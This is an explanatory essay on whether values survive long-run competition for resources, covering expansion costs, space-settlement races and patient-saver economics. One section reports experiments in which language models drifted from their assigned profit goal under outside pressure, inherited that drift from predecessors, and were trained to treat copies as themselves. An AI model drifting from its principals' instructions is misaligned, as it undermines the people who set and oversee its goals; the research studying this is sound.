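# Values that can wait and values tied to particular people and places: what each costs in a race for resources

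## Why competition may remove costly values, and why some values can wait

For more than twenty years, a small group of economists, philosophers and AI researchers has debated whether the things people care about can last through a very long competition for resources. These resources include land, energy, money, computing power and, in the far future, the matter of other star systems. The competitors may be families, firms, states, or AI systems that pursue goals on their own. In this debate, a value is anything an agent cares about for its own sake, such as the happiness of strangers, the survival of a forest or the worship of a god.

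Acting on most values uses resources that could otherwise go toward growth. If a family gives a tenth of its income to a temple, a neighboring family with the same income that invests that tenth instead will eventually be richer. The *expansion tax* on a value is the growth its holder gives up compared with a rival who cares only about growth. The debate is about which values have a high expansion tax, which have almost none, and whether a high tax means that the value eventually disappears.

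### Hanson's selection argument

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the best-known statement of the pessimistic view in *This is the Dream Time* (2009). He pointed out that income per person has risen lately only because total income has grown faster than population, and that this cannot go on for ever. An income that doubled every century would multiply by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy holds only some 10⁷⁰ atoms. Births have no comparable limit on how fast they can increase. People in rich nations have fewer children than they used to, but some groups within those nations, such as the Hutterites (a communal Christian farming people of North America) and the Mormons, grow much faster than their neighbours. Unless a strong central authority prevents it, such groups will in time outgrow the economy and bring incomes down to near subsistence.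 Hanson called the present a "dreamtime", a short period in which people are so rich that they can act on false beliefs, and on values that do nothing to increase their numbers, without suffering much for it.

Twelve years later, in *On Evolved Values* (2021), he extended the argument from birth rates to values in general. Agents differ in how much they spend on anything other than producing more agents like themselves, and they pass these tendencies on through genes, upbringing or design. Those who spend less on other things leave more successors. Those who spend more need not suffer or die out, and their line may grow indefinitely, but if it grows more slowly than its rivals, its share of the total will still approach zero. Hanson accepted that a person might be content to pursue present values with present resources, but wrote that such a person must then accept that tendencies like theirs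 will become "a declining fraction of future behavior".

He used the colour purple to illustrate what he thought was a common mistake, which is to feel that your taste is winning because you have persuaded many people to adopt it. The taste spreads as part of a package, together with the people, habits and institutions that promote it. If promoting purple slows the reproduction of the rest of the package, the promoters dwindle and the colour then falls out of use. By his account, the same is true of generosity. A person who builds a bridge for everybody, at the expense of whatever made them a bridge builder, helps civilisation now but leaves it with fewer such people later.

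Finally, Hanson expected that enough further evolution would produce descendants who know that they value having descendants and treat everything else as a means to it. He described this as one of the most disturbing predictions he knew. Humans mostly do not want descendants in the abstract. They have a jumble of habits and desires that led to descendants in their ancestors' conditions but can misfire when conditions change. A creature that knew it wanted more descendants, and reasoned from there, should do better across varied and changing environments.

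A reader of the 2009 essay had objected that rulers will restrict births wherever births cause them trouble. In his later essay, Hanson treats a world government with rules about who may reproduce as one more environment, in which selection favours whoever is best at winning the government's favour, just as it favours whoever pleases the mob where mobs punish deviance. The only way out he could see was to stop evolution or nearly stop it. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens, and would risk slow decay before then. He did not think it was worth doing. In a note added the same evening, he allowed that there may be many possible equilibria, including some in which maximal reproduction also serves other values, but he doubted that anyone could maintain such an equilibrium for long.

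The claim about shares is almost arithmetic if successors inherit the tendency to spend and the spending permanently lowers growth. The claim about what descendants will want is much less secure, because selection acts on what creatures do. Hanson himself writes that evolved values should be "roughly behaviorally-equivalent" to wanting many descendants. An agent that wants something else, and has worked out that it must first multiply to get it, behaves like a pure reproducer for as long as the contest lasts.

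### Gathering first and spending later

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, built a reply on this point in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Whatever an agent wants from the future, he argued, it has reason to survive, to gather resources and to defend itself. Suppose that one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first would be foolish to start by making people happy while its rival expanded unopposed. It does better to expand as well, or to join with others in halting the rival, and to turn to happiness once it holds a secure share. (Carl Shulman made much the same case about space probes.)

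History does not look much like this, and Christiano tried to explain why. Animals do not plan backwards from a distant goal; they follow drives that happen to lead to growth. Parents cannot copy their values into their children. A foundation that hopes to last for generations has to hire from the general population, so its values slowly drift back towards the ordinary. AI systems might remove these obstacles, since they could plan over long spans and make successors that share their goals exactly. Selection would then still favour patience, but not one final goal over another. Christiano expected influence to pass, over a thousand years or so, to those who had cared all along about what would happen that far ahead, and he expected preferences about one's own near future to die off. So even on this hopeful account, values whose holders cannot or will not wait would lose.

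Christiano later made the reply more precise and named it after a proof in game theory. In a game such as Hex, where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. By analogy, the *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would bring them about as much *flexible influence*. Christiano calls influence flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, a condition he included because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run. He offered the assumption as a crude approximation and listed ways in which it might fail.

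The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, described the standard picture with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. The two fight, bargain and build in identical ways until the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. He then looked for agents whose values do affect how they compete. His main example was an agent with *locust values*, which values fast growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A locust that arrives in a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maximizer can copy that move, because they need the galaxy's resources to make happy minds or paperclips.

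Carlsmith distinguished competition with locusts from an ordinary wasteful race, such as an arms race, in which every party would prefer that all slowed down, so a binding agreement would help everyone. Locusts don't want to slow down, so such an agreement would offer them nothing. Whether waste on that scale would actually increase speed or give a military advantage depends on the physics of space travel and war, in which he claimed no expertise. One commenter on the talk put the chance that space favours the defender at perhaps 80%, in which case a patient agent could keep what it had already taken, even against locusts.

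The whole reply also assumes that there can be a *value-stable agent*, one that keeps the same final goals over time and passes them on unchanged to its copies. Present AI systems fall short of this. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated hedge fund and told them to maximise profit, while a stream of news and messages pressed them to favour low-emission companies instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its instructions. The researchers then had the stronger models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several kept drifting. Others recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the different versions of the test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But the stronger models failed when they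 took over from another system, and a value-stable agent would have to keep its goals through a great many such handovers.

Other work from 2026 is mixed. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, had six models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions, more than 100 times in one run. A core of professed values (honesty, clarity, curiosity) stayed intact in the instructions, though the models' conduct might still have changed. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five models that an identical deployment was running elsewhere, and the models identified the copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. After training on flat statements that the model *is* its objective, the figure was 80%. Models trained on such ideas of the self also tended to build a successor as their own continuation when they had control over it. Developers therefore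 seem able to instil, by accident or on purpose, a disposition to carry one's goals forward in copies. This evidence comes from choices in written scenarios, which are quite different from an agent guarding its goals across centuries.

### The labour, the values and the valued things

Even if value-stable agents exist and machines can compete on behalf of human values, those values may not be safe. Carlsmith introduced a distinction that shows why, between labour, the value that directs it, and the thing valued. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children is the value that directs it, and the children are the thing valued. One person often fills all three roles, as when somebody works to pay for their own dinner, so it is easy to miss that the roles can be separate.

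Carlsmith thinks machines will eventually outcompete biological humans for labour, because for almost any task some machine will be more efficient. Human values could still survive. He sketched a future in which everyone has an AI assistant that earns, bargains and fights for them, then brings back resources for them to enjoy somewhere out of the way, where nothing has to be efficient. He called this picture alien and problematic in many respects, but thought its core was worth taking seriously.

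One burden on such an owner would be what researchers call an alignment tax, the resources needed to give an AI the right goals. Carlsmith was concerned with a burden that would remain without this tax, because it comes from the content of the values. For example, an owner who forbids lying has an assistant that cannot lie, however capable it is. The valued things may also be a burden. An owner's children are fragile even with the best guard in the world, while a rival without children needs no guard. Carlsmith included the protection of "frail biological humans" among the ways strategy-stealing might fail.

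There is some experimental evidence that values also affect an agent's labour. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, put short value statements in the instructions of an AI agent that repeatedly improved its own programs on six coding tasks. Compared with having no value statement, statements favouring openness to change raised the agent's average score, and statements favouring conserving what already worked lowered it. But these values were about how to work, and an agent could adopt openness to change in pursuit of any final goal, as strategy-stealing recommends. The result would count against Christiano's assumption only if some final goals prevented an agent from working in this more productive way.

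### Deferrable and fungible values

Gathering resources first and spending them later suits some values much better than others, depending on two properties. A value is *deferrable* if satisfying it much later loses little or nothing. It is *fungible* if any sufficient stock of matter, energy or money can satisfy it, wherever the stock came from. A value can have both properties, either one, or neither.

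| | Any sufficient resources will do | Something in particular has to survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Can wait** | Happiness for anyone at any time | A frozen person whom someone hopes to revive |
| **Cannot wait** | Relief of whoever is suffering today | One's mother living well this decade |

An agent that wants happiness, no matter whose or when, can put off creating it for a million years. If a disaster destroys half its resources, it has lost only the means to its goal, and it can replace them with resources from anywhere else. The strategy-stealing picture describes this kind of agent, and Carlsmith's utilitarian is one example.

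Some people arrange for a company to preserve their bodies at very low temperature after death, in the hope that later medicine will revive them. A daughter who wants her father back from such a state can wait until the science is ready, then pay for the revival with money from any source. But if his body thaws, no amount of money can replace it, unless she would accept a reconstruction as the same man. Her value is deferrable but not fungible, so unlike the utilitarian, she may be unable to make up for a loss with resources from elsewhere.

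A donor who wants to relieve whoever is suffering today is in the opposite position. It does not matter to this donor where the money comes from or which sufferers it reaches, but it has to reach them today. A larger gift in a century would help other people and do nothing for those suffering now. Someone who wants their mother to live well this decade faces both difficulties, because the help has to come soon and has to reach her in particular.

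*Present-bound values* are values about particular beings, places, practices or objects that exist now and could be lost. Hoping to revive a cryonically frozen father and wanting one's mother to have a good decade are both present-bound, but only the second is urgent. Wanting to help whoever is suffering today is urgent but not present-bound, because it isn't about any particular person. People may call all of these "caring about the here and now", but an argument that applies to one need not apply to the others.

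Deferrability and fungibility come in degrees, and they depend more on how a person conceives a value than on its object. One person loves a forest for its beauty and would accept an equally beautiful one grown later on other land, while another loves the particular forest behind their house and would not see the new one as a replacement. Two people may give the same sum to the same hospital, one for the sake of health in general and one for the sake of the neighbours. Most people's concern for human happiness probably mixes the general and the particular, with a good deal of extra weight on people who are already alive, so the ordinary version of a value may not be able to wait even when a philosopher's version can.

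### Four kinds of cost

A value can hold its owner back in four ways, and a value that escapes one of them may still incur another.

The smallest cost is usually *storage cost*, the resources needed to carry a goal, or a record of it, until the holder can act on it. This may be nearly the only cost for the patient utilitarian. Writing the goal down takes few resources, but making sure that every copy and successor still holds it may take many. Carlsmith noted that agents who do not care what their successors value avoid spending resources on preventing drift. If AI systems pick up their predecessors' errors as readily as the weaker performers did in the hedge-fund experiment, storage will take more resources than the word suggests.

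*Upkeep* is the resources that a holder must continually spend to preserve a valued thing. The frozen father needs coolant and a maintained building. The mother needs food, housing and medicine every year. Giving to whoever is suffering today resembles upkeep because it also requires continual spending, but it doesn't preserve any particular thing.

*Growth drag* is the lower growth rate that results when the holder of a value refuses to use certain resources or methods, as when a firm will not deceive its customers or a state will not mine a sacred valley. Unlike upkeep, it involves no direct expense. The difference matters over long periods, because upkeep of a fixed size takes a shrinking share of the wealth of an owner who is getting richer, while the loss from a lower growth rate compounds.

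*Exposure* is the weakness that comes from having something a rival can damage, threaten or manipulate. A utilitarian who values happiness anywhere has no special target for an enemy to attack, and losing resources hurts it as much as it would hurt anyone else. But an enemy can put pressure on a person by threatening their mother, even if the enemy is no richer and growing no faster. Guards reduce exposure but add to upkeep. A threat can also work without being carried out, so an exposed holder may lose control over its own decisions even while its wealth grows as fast as anyone's.

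## Space probes that carry a plan for happy lives

A utilitarian who can wait gives up almost nothing in a race for resources beyond the storage needed to carry the goal. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-run future, tried to estimate how much carrying it would handicap a civilisation racing to settle the universe. He imagined two civilisations that set out from neighbouring places at about the same time, with no other competitors. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. Like the patient utilitarian, they care very little about when this happens or which people and places are involved. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would compete almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly top speed until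 they reached the most distant galaxies open to them, and only then start to produce welfare.

### The weight of the instructions

Both sides would use self-replicating probes. Such a probe flies to a star, builds copies of itself and a launching system out of local material, and sends the copies onward. It would need an AI system able to run the operation, detailed star maps and a large technical library, which Shulman guessed might come to many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). He supposed that an instruction to switch to creating happy lives at the end would add about one part in a billion, or a gigabyte per exabyte, which is enough for the text of more than a thousand long books. The probe could also carry much less, such as an order to obey messages that follow behind the frontier.

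Data is in turn a small part of a probe, which also needs engines, fuel, factories and protection against impacts. Shulman therefore guessed that the instructions would slow the Eudaimonians by about one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by about a hundredth of a light-year, which light crosses in less than four days.

Four days could still matter if whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy. Shulman answered that chance factors, such as meteorite impacts, supernovae and uneven distances between stars, would matter far more. If luck moves each side's arrival by about a year in either direction, a four-day lag lowers the Eudaimonians' chance of arriving first from 50% to about 49.7%.

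These figures are guesses, and one reader objected that rich and varied lives would need a longer description than simple pleasure. If the slowdown were a thousand times greater, the lag would be ten years. The Eudaimonians would then need luck to change arrival times by decades over a journey of ten billion years, which seems plausible. Copying errors should not spoil the plan, since computers can compare redundant copies and correct mistakes far more reliably than living cells can.

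### Why the race has to end

Any constant handicap, however small, eventually decides an endless race. Shulman gave the example of two civilisations that start 10 light-years apart, one expanding a trillionth more slowly than the other. After 10 billion light-years, the slower one is barely behind. After a trillion trillion light-years, it is a trillion light-years behind, and the faster one has surrounded it and taken nearly everything outside. This is Hanson's point about shrinking shares, applied to territory.

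Shulman's argument therefore depends on a limit to how far anyone can go. There is such a limit because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow. In *Space races*, a study of the physics of very fast settlement, Sandberg (2018) put the limit for travel at light speed at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years. The reachable distance is proportional to the probe's speed, so a side whose probes are a trillionth slower can reach about three trillionths less volume. If the reachable universe holds around 10²² stars, as Sandberg estimated, that side loses about 30 billion stars.

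The limit also restricts the number of generations on which selection can act. Hanson argued in 1998 that interstellar settlers would come to value whatever kept them at the leading edge, and would burn up resources to stay there. His settlers made short hops, so there were many generations in which those keenest to stay in front could pull ahead. Sandberg considered probes that cross directly to other galaxies, which have few generations. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler drew a related distinction between selection among the members of one civilisation and selection among civilisations. He thought the first had much more room to operate, unless the civilisation fixed its values early. The Eudaimonians would have to fix theirs before the first launch.

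Hanson replied to Shulman in the comments and largely accepted the reasoning. He wrote that a group that held a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of the unburned resources. To do so, it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use a place for its own ends only after that place had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. That seems right, but somebody still has to want to build such a probe. A different reader doubted that anyone would, since the happy lives would bring the builders nothing. The reply was that a launch needs a huge effort by many people, who would be unlikely to support a machine that only makes more machines. If so,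 the need for public support would favour the Eudaimonians at the start.

### Burning galaxies for speed

Shulman thought that Locusts left behind the frontier would put everything into helping it along. They might take apart solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to make telescopes whose observations would briefly speed up the leaders by a trillionth. He thought the Eudaimonians would make such efforts too where they gave a noticeable boost, because a faster frontier would leave them more resources for happy lives in the end. They would stop as the universe filled up and there was less left to win, and they would have no reason to burn the resources of the last places they reached.

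Carlsmith imagined locusts that burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. They differ slightly from Shulman's locusts because they value consuming resources as well as spreading. Carlsmith thought that a utilitarian could neither copy them nor bargain with them. He compared cooperating with them to cooperating with a program that always betrays its partner, however well the partner behaves.

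Shulman's point answers much of this. Suppose that burning one more galaxy would win some number of galaxies that a rival would otherwise take. The Eudaimonians gain by burning it if that number is greater than one, whereas the Locusts will burn it if the number is greater than zero. The two sides will therefore behave alike early on, when each burned galaxy can lead to thousands of others. They will differ later, when burning a galaxy would win, say, a third of a galaxy on average. The Locusts will then take territory that the Eudaimonians let go, though they will burn more than they gain. So Carlsmith is right that the Eudaimonians cannot copy some of the Locusts' moves, but those moves come late and yield little.

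Copying does not reduce the waste, however. In the worst case, both sides would burn almost everything they passed. The loss from burning would still be limited, because most of a sphere's volume lies far from its centre. If the Eudaimonians burned every galaxy within half the distance they could travel, they would use one eighth of the total. The greater loss would be whatever the Locusts took. Shulman noted that even if the two sides divided the universe without waste, the result could be only half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

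Using a galaxy's resources to launch probes would also probably add little to their speed. Sandberg considered a stock of matter in which a fraction *f* becomes probes and the rest turns entirely into energy to launch them. Equating the available energy with the energy the probes need gives a top speed of *c*√(1 − *f*²), where *c* is the speed of light. If 50% of the stock is fuel, the probes reach 87% of light speed. With 90% they reach 99.5%, and with 99% they reach 99.995%. A probe already travelling at 99.5% of light speed cannot go 1% faster with any amount of fuel. By the same formula, going from 98% to 99% of light speed takes extra fuel with only about twice the probe's mass.

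Real probes would do worse because each has to brake on arrival. To brake from about 99.5% of light speed, even a perfect rocket would have to set out with about 20 times the mass of its cargo. Dust and radiation also become dangerous at such speeds. Sandberg concluded that powering the fastest feasible expansion would use a very small share of the resources within reach.

He allowed two exceptions, both concerning the number of probes. A route may be so dangerous that only a huge fleet could get one probe through. Or two rivals may both have reached the highest possible speed, so that each can improve its chances only by sending more probes. In either case, building probes could use up any amount of matter. If Carlsmith's locusts have an advantage in the race, it probably comes from one of these two cases.

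Enjoying burning resources could even hold them back. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources immediately spends them on a trip to a star 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it left directly, but it can arrive after 214 if it first gathers resources nearby. The richer group could have done the same and stayed ahead, so its mistake was to spend too soon. An agent that valued growth alone would avoid that mistake, but one that also enjoyed consumption might not. Sandberg's analysis also implies that differences in starting wealth matter far more than Shulman's trillionth, since the richer of two well-informed groups can copy the other's plan and travel faster.

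Carlsmith conceded that his example was "a little cheat-sy". He had chosen the values that would be hardest to compete with, and real competition might never produce them. But he thought that competition pushes agents somewhat in that direction, by rewarding those who come to value power or growth for their own sake. He tried to be fair to the locusts, noting that they would have to be highly intelligent and might be conscious, if any mind that can model itself is conscious. He still thought the best futures would need considerable restraint on such values, perhaps a ban on creating agents that hold them, and he found the power needed to enforce a ban frightening.

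### Keeping what the probes have taken

The Eudaimonians' plan also requires them to hold each galaxy they reach, perhaps for a very long time. In the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, the commenter who gave an 80% chance that defence beats attack in space argued that distances are very large, so the first to arrive can protect its resources with a small share of them unless an attacker sends far more. He concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose perhaps 20% of the value of the future. The essay *What to do in a vulnerable universe* also predicts that physics will favour the defender.

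According to *war in space* (2026), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a civilisation that commanded a whole galaxy might be able to direct a laser of 10³⁵ watts at a planet in the next one. Blowing the Earth apart would take about 10³² joules, so a thousandth of a second would be enough. The victim would have no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam. But nobody can steer the beam after firing, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. Someone aiming from there sees our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago and must predict where a target will be 2.5 million years from now. That is feasible for a star, but not for a settlement that changes course at random.

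The commenter granted that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge, in which case an owner who wanted to stay safe would have to do without them. This would mainly hurt agents like the Eudaimonians, who want to use their resources well. He also worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space collapses into a different state and the collapse spreads at close to the speed of light. He put the chance that an advanced civilisation could cause it at around 40%. Even an agent with no particular person or place to protect is therefore somewhat exposed, because it needs the universe to last.

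Sandberg assumed that nobody can profitably seize a galaxy. Its owner could threaten to waste everything in it before an invader arrived, so the invader would lose the resources it used for the journey. He made an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. Carlsmith's locusts may be such invaders, since they would not obviously mind the waste. The Eudaimonians would be threatening to destroy what they had waited for. If space turns out to favour the attacker, Carlsmith expected an arms race that no treaty could end, because locusts would willingly build weapons.

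### When the holder also hates suffering

The Eudaimonians can postpone happy lives because they count nothing on the way as bad. Buhler compared agents with "humane values", who like pleasure and hate suffering, with "positive utilitarians", who like pleasure and count nothing as bad. If the humane agents expect to cause *x* units of suffering for every ten units of value when they expand at full speed, their *disvalue penalty* is *x*/10. For the positive utilitarians it is zero, so they can launch at once. The humane agents have reason to spend time and resources working out how to expand safely, or whether to expand at all.

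Buhler accepted that the humane agents could put off some of this work, such as learning to create happy minds without causing suffering as a by-product. But they would have to prepare for conflict with other civilisations before meeting them. If the expansion relied on computer programs that could suffer, they would have to deal with the suffering before running them. They would also need to guard their goals more carefully, since an error that turned a plan for happiness into a plan for misery would be far worse for them than for agents who didn't mind misery.

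How much this matters depends partly on whether later happiness can make up for earlier suffering. One reader of Shulman's argument worried that a probe running out of energy might feel something like starvation. The reply was that probes would be mostly engine, fuel and shielding, with little room for thought, so whatever they felt would be small beside the lives that came later. This should satisfy an agent that cares about the sum of happiness and suffering, but not one that refuses to trade one against the other, since it believes later happiness cannot make up for the harm. Only the first agent can fully defer what it values, though both would say they care about happiness and suffering.

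A rival can use the time that caution takes. If the humane agents stopped to think for a thousand years, they would fall about 100,000 times as far behind as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought an early race to launch probes could be as damaging as locusts, because it would penalise anyone who wanted to reflect first.

But a later probe can overtake an earlier one if it is faster. Sandberg calculated that over a billion light-years, for probes near the speed of light, a speed improvement of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. A thousand-year pause would therefore be worthwhile if engineers found an improvement of one part in a million in that time. A young civilisation could reasonably expect such an improvement, so it could use the pause to think. Once its technology had stopped improving, each further year of thought would put it a year behind.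 Sandberg also noted that a weaker group might do best to launch early and in secret, which would put pressure on everyone else to hurry.

Some people who hate suffering would not settle space at all. *The Case Against The Stars*, a book that grew out of an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, criticises the case for settling space by surveying the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Anyone it persuaded to stay at home would face the largest possible expansion tax and leave the stars to people who cared less about suffering. A strong defence also doesn't help these people the way it helps the Eudaimonians because, as another commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out, if nobody can conquer a distant settlement, nobody can fight a just war to stop cruelty there.

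One response to Buhler reached the opposite conclusion. Agents who hated suffering enough might deliberately set off vacuum decay, which no rival could stop, and so win by destroying themselves. Buhler was unsure, but thought competition would favour indifference to suffering much more straightforwardly than it would favour a wish to end everything.

### When the holder rules out certain methods

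Moral limits on methods, such as Carlsmith's ban on lying, are even harder to postpone. In a race to settle space, an agent with such limits might refuse to take inhabited star systems, break treaties or use workers that suffer. It cannot make up for a broken treaty by keeping other treaties after it has won. The agent may value happy lives anywhere, a goal that can wait, but its limits apply throughout the race.

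How much this slows growth depends on whether there is another good method. A commenter on Buhler's essay imagined that civilisations could fully develop their technology only by covering half their planets with computer chips. A civilisation that found this abhorrent would fall behind and lose to those that went ahead. But there might be several ways to develop the technology, in which case an agent that refused one could use another.

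How much a moral limit slows expansion also depends on how often it applies. In earlier work, Sandberg and a colleague estimated that a newly settled system takes about 40 years to put to use. If moral limits doubled this to 80, probes that crossed between galaxies and stopped once every billion light-years would lose 400 years over 10 billion light-years. Probes that crossed our own galaxy in hops of 10 light-years would make about 10,000 stops and lose 400,000 years, four times as long as the flight itself. A limit that makes little difference between galaxies could therefore mean losing nearly all the resources in a race across one.

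Rivals may have scruples too. Carlsmith noted that scruples are a disadvantage only against competitors who do not share them, and nobody knows who the competitors would be. One reader of Buhler's essay thought selection for greedy values was fairly weak within our civilisation, because the people now trying to control advanced AI seemed greedier than average, but not drastically. Buhler replied that this was unsurprising because the race to settle space had not yet begun.

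## Patient savers, and the arithmetic of spending now or later

Savers and spenders already compete on Earth, and economists have studied that contest for about a century. Christiano drew on it when he claimed that selection favours patience. Patient investors, he wrote, earn higher returns and end up with much of the wealth. People who care about later generations may have more children for that reason. People who care what government will look like in a hundred years will work on that, while others try to win current disputes. Economists have worked out the finance example precisely enough to calculate what a given kind of spending costs.

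### Patient households

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, published *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* in 1928. Near the end of the paper, he considered a society whose families differ in how heavily they discount the future, meaning how much less they value a good thing because it comes later. He guessed that the thriftiest families would end up with all the comfort wealth can bring, while the rest would live at bare subsistence.

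The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. Households in his model earn wages and can save, but they cannot borrow against future wages. As they accumulate capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets), the return on it falls until it is just enough to compensate the most patient household for waiting. At that return, everyone else prefers spending to saving, so they use up their savings and live on their wages, and the most patient household ends up owning all the capital.

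Savers also have to choose investments. Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked in 1992 which investors survive in a market where all save at the same rate. They found that the winners were those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which investors call the Kelly rule. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bettor doubles the stake on heads and loses it on tails. Betting everything on every toss gives the highest expected winnings, but the chance of surviving ten tosses is 0.6%. Under the Kelly rule, the bettor stakes a fifth of their wealth each time, and it grows by about 2% per toss. The wealth of a more cautious person who bets a tenth grows by about 1.5%, and after 1,000 tosses will typically be less than 1% of the Kelly bettor's. So keeping an extra margin of safety for the sake of somebody alive today may slow the growth of a saver's wealth.

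In 2006 Blume and Easley studied markets in which people can insure against any event. They found that survival in these markets depended on how patient people were and how accurate their beliefs were, not on their attitudes to risk. A poor forecaster could outlast a better one by being more patient.

### When wages disappear

Becker's impatient households lose their capital but keep their wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI could take the wages too. They revived the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. They thought he was wrong about the past, because a worker has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers multiply, their owners earn less on each one and wages rise. But if robots can do every job, capital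 no longer needs workers, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In a later essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell noted that every standard model has this result if automation goes far enough.

If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would be extreme but stable. Trammell and Patel expected it to keep growing, because the rich save more and can buy into private firms that are closed to small investors. In their account, the people who end up owning almost everything start out richest, save the most, invest in the most Kelly-like way, and are best able to bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Today a spendthrift's heir can still get a job, but Trammell and Patel wrote that after full automation a family would find it essentially impossible to recover from a splurge.

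This differs from Hanson's expectation that groups with many children, such as the Hutterites, will win. When income comes from capital, having more children mostly divides the inheritance into smaller shares. Trammell and Patel thought birth rates would decide which groups win only if governments permanently capped inequality, for instance by taxing large savers.

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an essay for his newsletter Economic Forces. He argued that capital can outgrow everything else only if its return stays above what savers require for waiting plus the value machines lose each year, for ever and however much capital there is. A shortage of land or energy would eventually bring the return down. Fast progress would also make machines obsolete sooner, so their owners would lose more each year. Capital's share of income might then settle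 at 60% or 70%, and capital would stop growing relative to labour.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Returns might stay high for centuries before land or energy became scarce, which would be long enough to decide who owned nearly everything. But Albrecht's objection means that nobody should treat a growth rate as permanent, including those in the calculations below.

Patient people can also have good or bad goals. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tested Christiano's optimism with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population rises if it spreads faster than average. He began with a well-meaning 1% who cared about the distant future and spread 50% faster each year than the short-sighted majority. Within ten years they made up 60% of the population. He then added fanatics, who also cared about the distant future,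 started at 0.2% and spread 20% faster than the well-meaning group. The well-meaning group's share rose to just over 20% and then fell, while the fanatics' share kept growing. Crawford thought it implausible that either group would spread faster for ever. Still, the model shows that selection for patience gives no special help to kind people, and that among patient people it favours those who give up least.

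### Three ways of falling behind

How much a holder gives up depends on the form the spending takes. Suppose a holder starts with wealth *W*₀ = 100, which grows at a rate *g*, and a rival with the same wealth and growth rate spends nothing. After *t* years the rival has *W*₀e^(*gt*). The examples use growth of 5% a year and then 50%, because Trammell and Patel expected interest rates under full automation to be many times higher than 5%.

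If the holder spends a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, it grows at *g* − *c* and reaches *W*₀e^((*g*−*c*)*t*) after *t* years. The rival's wealth reaches *W*₀e^(*gt*), so the holder has e^(−*ct*) times as much as the rival, whatever the growth rate *g*. A holder who spends 1% a year has 37% of the rival's wealth after a century and 0.7% after five centuries.

Faster growth does help this holder if the race ends at a certain size rather than on a certain date. If the race ends when the rival's wealth has grown a millionfold, it lasts 276 years at 5% growth, and the holder finishes with 6% of the rival's wealth. At 50% growth it lasts less than 28 years, and the holder finishes with 76%.

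Faster growth doesn't help a family that gives a tenth of its income to a temple keep up with the rival, because the family's income, and so its giving, rises with the growth rate. At 5% growth it gives away 0.5% of its wealth each year, and at 50% growth it gives away 5%. In either case, the family has 25% as much wealth as the rival when the rival has grown a millionfold.

Now suppose that the holder spends the same sum *U* every year. They could set aside a fund of *U*/*g* on the first day and pay for everything from its yearly return, leaving the rest to grow as fast as the rival's wealth. The spending therefore costs them a one-time fraction, *U*/(*gW*₀), of their starting wealth. If *U* = 1 and *W*₀ = 100, the fund takes 20 at 5% growth and only 2 at 50%. The ratio of the holder's wealth to the rival's falls towards 80% in the first case and 98% in the second.

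Growth becomes impossible when *U* reaches *gW*₀, because the fund would then need all the holder's wealth. In this example, that happens at 5 a year with 5% growth and at 50 a year with 50% growth. A holder who spends 6 a year at 5% growth runs out of money in about 36 years. Starting wealth matters just as much. With 25 instead of 100, spending 1 a year at 5% growth takes 80% of the holder's wealth, so spending that a rich person can easily cover can make growth impossible for a poorer one.

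The bill also has to stay fixed. If it rises by a rate *u* each year, the fund must be *U*/(*g* − *u*). At 5% growth, a bill of 1 that rises by 3% a year needs a fund of 50, and one that rises by 4% needs the whole 100. If the bill rises as fast as the holder's wealth, no fund is large enough, and the holder must go back to spending a fixed fraction of that wealth.

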